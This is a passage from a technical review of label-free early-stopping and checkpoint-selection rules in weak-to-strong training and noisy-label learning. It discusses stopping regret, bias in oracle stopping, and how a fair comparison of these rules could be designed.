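*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) studies confidence in actual weak-to-strong training, though not as a stopping rule. It looks for cases where the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is uncertain, and calls these "blind-spot deception". The term does not imply any intent to deceive.

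The student's confidence score is its preference, between 0 and 1, for the reply that human labellers preferred. An error counts as a blind-spot case if the student's score is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. The measure is the share of the student's errors that are blind-spot cases.

They trained Llama models on two preference datasets, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for the supervisor and for the student, which gave eight settings. Across the eight, the variance of the student's scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of blind-spot errors. Without the most extreme setting, the correlation was 0.89. That setting used reinforcement learning for both models, and 45.7% of the student's errors in it were blind-spot cases.

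The ranking was not perfect. On one dataset, a student with a variance of 0.041 had 16.2% blind-spot errors, while another with a variance of 0.050 had only 7.3%. Osooli and colleagues treat the results as exploratory and propose variance as an early warning, but leave its use for early stopping and checkpoint selection to future work.

A stopping rule could not use this variance as defined, because the score depends on which reply humans preferred. Suppose a student always gives its own choice a probability of 90%. If it is always right, every score is 0.9 and the variance is zero. If it is wrong on 20% of comparisons, those scores are 0.1 and the variance is about 0.10. Without true labels, the trainer would see 90% confidence in both cases. Confident errors themselves increase the variance, which may explain part of the correlation.

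## How far the rules land from the best checkpoint

Only one published comparison seems to measure the stopping regret of a label-free rule in weak-to-strong training. Research on noisy labels and ordinary fine-tuning includes several related measurements. All of them depend on an estimate of the best checkpoint's accuracy, which is easy to get wrong.

### Language tasks with a weak supervisor

Burns and colleagues compared three checkpoints of each student on their language tasks: the last one after two epochs, the one selected by early stopping on weak labels, and the one with the highest accuracy on true labels. The median PGR of the checkpoints selected on true labels was 15 percentage points higher than that of the last checkpoints and 10 points higher than that of the checkpoints selected on weak labels.

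Stopping on weak labels gained about 5 points of PGR over training to the end. That is a third of what perfect stopping would have gained, and it leaves a regret of about 10 points. If the supervisor and the strong ceiling are 20 points of accuracy apart, that regret equals about 2 points of accuracy.

The medians cover every supervisor-student pair and all the language tasks, including pairs of similar size, which usually have less to gain from stopping early. For pairs of very different sizes, the regret was about 15 points, but a confidence loss reduced it to about 5.

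A median can stay the same even when a minority of runs gain a lot. Suppose three students end training with PGRs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and perfect stopping would raise only the first, to 0.5. The median would stay at 0.5, although the average gain would be 0.1. "A third" is therefore a rough figure for the whole collection and may not describe any particular run.

The error bars show the standard error of the mean, which is normally calculated as if the results were independent. Here, many results share a dataset, a supervisor or a student, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the bars show.

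There is no similar figure for the reward models, because Burns and colleagues used no stopping rule there.

### Text with random and rule-based errors

*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu et al.) tested both random label errors and the errors of simple labelling rules. It compared BERT trained until its loss converged with the checkpoint that scored best on noisy validation labels. It also measured how much less accurate this checkpoint was than one selected on true labels.

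| Data and share of wrong labels | Trained to convergence | Selected on noisy labels | Loss compared with selecting on true labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news, 40% random | 84.5% | 92.4% | 0.1 |
| English news, 70% random | 43.8% | 85.5% | 2.0 |
| Film reviews, 45% random | 59.0% | 80.1% | 1.8 |
| Yorùbá news, 33% from rules | 63.9% | 64.7% | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Hausa news, 50% from rules | 47.0% | 47.0% | 1.1 to 1.9 |

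(The ranges cover two ways of training the model.)

When the label errors were random, choosing a checkpoint with noisy validation labels captured more than 90% of the gain that true labels would have brought. With rule-based errors, it captured less than half of the gain in Yorùbá and none in Hausa. Even true labels would have added only a point or two in those languages, so no stopping rule could have prevented most of the damage from the wrong labels.

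The rule-based results resemble those of Burns and colleagues, whose supervisors also made errors that followed patterns. But the similar fractions may be a coincidence, because the differences in Yorùbá and Hausa are small compared with the variation between runs, and selecting on true validation labels can also miss the best checkpoint.

### Medical images

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* covers seven datasets and gives three accuracies for every training method: the best during training, the accuracy at the epoch that scored highest on noisy validation labels, and the average over the last few epochs. There is no weak supervisor in the usual sense, although one type of label error comes from a model.

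To create these errors, the researchers trained a classifier on correctly labelled images and applied it to the training images. For each image, they removed the true class from the classifier's probabilities. They then gave the image a random chance of being mislabelled and drew any wrong label from the remaining probabilities, so a wrong label is likely to be a class to which the classifier gave a relatively high probability.

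The table shows ordinary training without any protection against noise, averaged over the datasets in each row.

| Label errors | Datasets | Best | Selected on noisy labels | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 1 | 94.4% | 91.3% | 84.0% |
| 50% random | 1 | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| 20% from a model's confusions | 4 | 89.7% | 89.4% | 86.8% |
| 50% from a model's confusions | 4 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 60.4% |
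| 90% from a model's confusions | 4 | 22.0% | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| Real labelling errors | 3 | 58.4% | 53.6% | 49.7% |

At 20% and 50%, the rule captured more than 90% of the possible gain on the model-generated errors. The mislabelled images were chosen at random, and the model determined only which wrong label each was likely to get. A weak supervisor's errors are concentrated on the questions that are hard for it, which is probably why the rule did much worse in weak-to-strong training.

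At 90% label noise, the rule did worse than training to the end. Some wrong label was usually more common than the correct one, so a network could score well on the validation labels by reproducing the errors.

On the three datasets with real errors, the rule captured about 45% of the possible gain on average, but the results varied widely. Community health workers labeled one set of retinal photographs, which is close to having a human weak supervisor, and a consensus of experts provided the true labels. The rule captured most of the gain on this set, reaching 59.4%, compared with 61.5% for the best epoch and 46.4% for the last epochs. For the chest X-rays, software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. The rule reached 34.3%, below both the best epoch (43.1%) and the last epochs (37.1%).

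The training method also matters. The benchmark covers ordinary training and ten methods designed for noisy labels, which makes 33 combinations with the three real datasets. In 13 of these, the rule's checkpoint was less accurate than the last epochs.

Small differences between these numbers are unreliable because each is an average of only three runs. In a few cases, the selected checkpoint appears to beat the best one. For one method on images of blood cells, the selected checkpoint scores 90.5% and the best scores 85.0%, which is impossible if both figures come from the same runs.

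### Fine-tuning on correct labels

A trainer also needs to know what a selection rule does when there is little or no peak. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* studied language models with up to 14 billion parameters that were trained to answer maths and commonsense questions using ordinary training data, without a weak supervisor. In a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points of accuracy.

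The researchers compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint from a finished run. The first used the model's accuracy on labelled validation questions, and the second used its loss on the validation answers. The third was the label-free rule, which selects the checkpoint whose answers most often match the run's most common answers.

The table shows how much each rule gained over the last checkpoint on separate test questions, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

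| Selection rule | Maths, 60 runs | Commonsense, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled validation accuracy | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Agreement between checkpoints | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |
| Validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Neither of the first two rules clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint, even though one used correct labels for about 300 maths questions or 1,024 commonsense questions. Selecting by validation loss was worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

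More validation data helped a little. With only 32 labelled maths questions, selecting by accuracy averaged 0.31 points below the last checkpoint. With the full set, it averaged 0.01 points above, but results varied: it gained accuracy in nine of the 19 combinations of model, task and training settings and lost accuracy in the other ten.

These results are compatible with the larger gains in weak-to-strong training. The models here were trained on correct labels, so they had no supervisor's errors to copy, and later training was less likely to reduce their accuracy. The learning rate also fell steadily towards the end of each run, which may have favoured the last checkpoint. The results do show that even when checkpoints differ by several points, a rule may be unable to find a better one than the last.

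The label-free agreement rule did about as well as labelled validation here, but that may not hold once a student copies a supervisor's errors.

### Comparisons between label-free rules

Most label-free rules were tested in separate experiments with different networks and datasets, so their published regrets are hard to compare. Label Wave's regret of less than a point, for example, comes from its own paper's experiments on image and news data.

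Two studies compare several rules under the same conditions. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a rule based on how well the gradients of individual examples align with the network's weights, and compares it with selection on validation data, Label Wave and gradient disparity. On CIFAR-10, with and without human labelling errors, the new rule's checkpoints were on average 0.4 points more accurate than those selected on validation data and 0.67 points more accurate than Label Wave's. Each result is an average of three runs, and the networks started from random weights.

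Baygorrea and Gomes measured regret, the number of points a stopping rule loses compared with the best epoch, on handwritten digits. With up to 40% random label errors, their complexity rule lost 0.2 to 0.4 points, and stopping with Label Wave or noisy validation labels lost a similar amount. On correctly labelled data, however, the complexity rule lost 1.9 points because it stopped training too early.

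In these image experiments, the choice among good rules usually changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. In the weak-to-strong experiment, stopping based on weak labels achieved only a third of the possible gain. The kind of label error may therefore matter more than the choice of rule, but confirming this would require comparing several rules on weak supervisors.

### The best score is partly luck

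Oracle stopping often picks a checkpoint that scored well on the test questions partly by luck, so it tends to overstate the best accuracy, and the overstatement can be large.

Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher scores each one on a different set of 1,000 questions. The typical sampling error is 1.3 points, so the highest of the 20 scores will be about 2.4 points too high on average. Oracle stopping would appear to gain about 2.4 points over the last checkpoint, even though all 20 are equally accurate. If the supervisor and the strong ceiling are 10 points apart, this is a false gain of about 24 points in PGR.

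The bias is smaller when all checkpoints answer the same questions, as they do in most experiments. An unusually easy test set then raises all the scores together, and only questions that some checkpoints get right and others get wrong can falsely put one checkpoint ahead. If any two checkpoints differ in this way on 5% of the questions, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.9 points too high. When the gap is 10 points, this still adds about 9 points to PGR.

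The bias is always upwards, so averaging over many tasks does not remove it. Burns and colleagues warn that their best accuracies may be slightly overstated for this reason. An overstated oracle makes stopping rules look worse than they are. For example, if 3 of the oracle's 15 points were luck, stopping on weak labels would have captured 5 of 12 points, or 42%, instead of 5 of 15, or 33%.

Researchers can avoid this bias by selecting the best checkpoint on one half of the test set and scoring it on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. When the fine-tuning study did this with 75 runs, the selected checkpoint was 1.33 points more accurate than the last checkpoint on the half used for selection, but only 0.05 points more accurate on the other half.

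The best checkpoint's real advantage over the last one probably lies between the two numbers. With limited test data, the checkpoint that scores highest on one half is often not the best one, so its score on the other half tends to be lower than the best checkpoint's real accuracy. Its score on the half used to select it tends to be higher. The smaller number therefore does not prove that the last checkpoint was as good as any other.

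A rule that uses no labels can also look better by chance on the questions used to select the checkpoint. When the agreement rule selected a checkpoint using half of the questions, that checkpoint scored 0.28 points higher than the last checkpoint on those questions but 0.03 points lower on the other half. A test of a label-free rule should therefore use separate inputs for selection and scoring, even though the rule never uses the answers.

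### Missing by many steps

The number of steps between a rule's checkpoint and the best one is a misleading measure of the rule when accuracy hardly changes around its peak. A rule that stops 200 steps late may lose 0.1 points in one run, while another that stops 20 steps early may lose 3 points if accuracy is still rising steeply.

On a flat peak, the position of the best checkpoint is also mostly random. If ten checkpoints in a row are almost equally accurate, a different test set could easily make another of them the best. The accuracy lost relative to the best checkpoint is a more stable measure, and it is what matters to the trainer.

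### Settings that someone chose with true labels

If researchers use true labels to tune a rule's settings, such as patience, the regret they report will be lower than a trainer without true labels should expect.

Baygorrea and Gomes tried nine versions of Label Wave. They ranked 16 label-free candidates using the true labels of half the test set and measured regret on the other half, which avoids the bias of choosing and scoring on the same images. But as they point out, the ranking still required true labels for the task.

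A more realistic approach is to choose the settings on tasks that have true labels and then keep them fixed for new tasks. Burns and colleagues tuned their training methods in a similar way, using smaller models and eight of the datasets, which left the full GPT-4 model and most of the datasets for testing. It is unknown whether a stopping rule's settings would carry over in this way. The best patience probably depends on the number of weak labels, the learning rate and the difference in size between the two models.

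### A fair test

A direct comparison of stopping rules in weak-to-strong training could work as follows:

1. Choose a range of tasks and of supervisor and student sizes, including pairs for which no peak is likely.
2. Train each pair with several random seeds. Let every run continue to the end, and save checkpoints at regular intervals, starting with the untrained student.
3. Fix all the settings of every rule in advance, using other tasks.
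4. Apply all the rules to the same saved checkpoints. Give them the same unlabelled inputs and held-out weak labels, with no overlap with the test questions.
5. Select the oracle's checkpoint on one half of the test set, and score the oracle, the rules and the baselines on the other half. Then swap the halves.
6. Report accuracy, PGR and regret for each pair of models as well as the overall averages.

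The researchers apply the rules to finished runs so that they can compare them all on the same checkpoints. If one rule actually ended training, there would be no later checkpoints on which to test the others. The researchers can still work out where each rule would have stopped and how much computation it would have saved.

The last checkpoint is the most important baseline, because a rule can closely match stopping on true labels and still do worse than training to the end. In Toner and Storkey's image experiments, stopping on noisy labels nearly always matched stopping on true labels, but it beat training to the end in only 75% of cases.

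A fixed step budget is another useful baseline. For example, researchers could find on other tasks that half an epoch usually works well, then stop every new run at that point. If a rule cannot beat this baseline, monitoring the student has gained nothing. Many runs lower the learning rate on a schedule, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run can differ from the final checkpoint of a run planned to be short. Ideally, the test should include both kinds of checkpoint.

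Weak baselines can make a rule look much better than it is. Baygorrea and Gomes's rule reduced the loss of accuracy by an average of 16.3 points compared with the baselines they had specified in advance, but it had no clear advantage once they added methods designed for early stopping. Comparing a rule with a randomly chosen checkpoint is an easy additional check, similar to Zhu and colleagues' use of random training settings in *Weaker Than You Think*.

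The test also needs enough data to detect realistic differences. If exactly one of two checkpoints is right on 10% of the questions, the sampling error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1 point with 1,000 questions and half a point with 4,000. When the supervisor and ceiling are 10 points apart, half a point of accuracy is 5 points of PGR, as much as Burns and colleagues' rule gained over the last checkpoint. A single task would rarely settle which rule is better, so the researchers would have to combine results from many tasks.

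More seeds on the same task can only partly substitute for more tasks, because the runs share the same supervisor's errors and the same test questions. The fine-tuning study handles a similar problem by calculating uncertainty from resampled combinations of model, task and settings, keeping all the seeds of each combination together. A weak-to-strong test could resample whole tasks in the same way.
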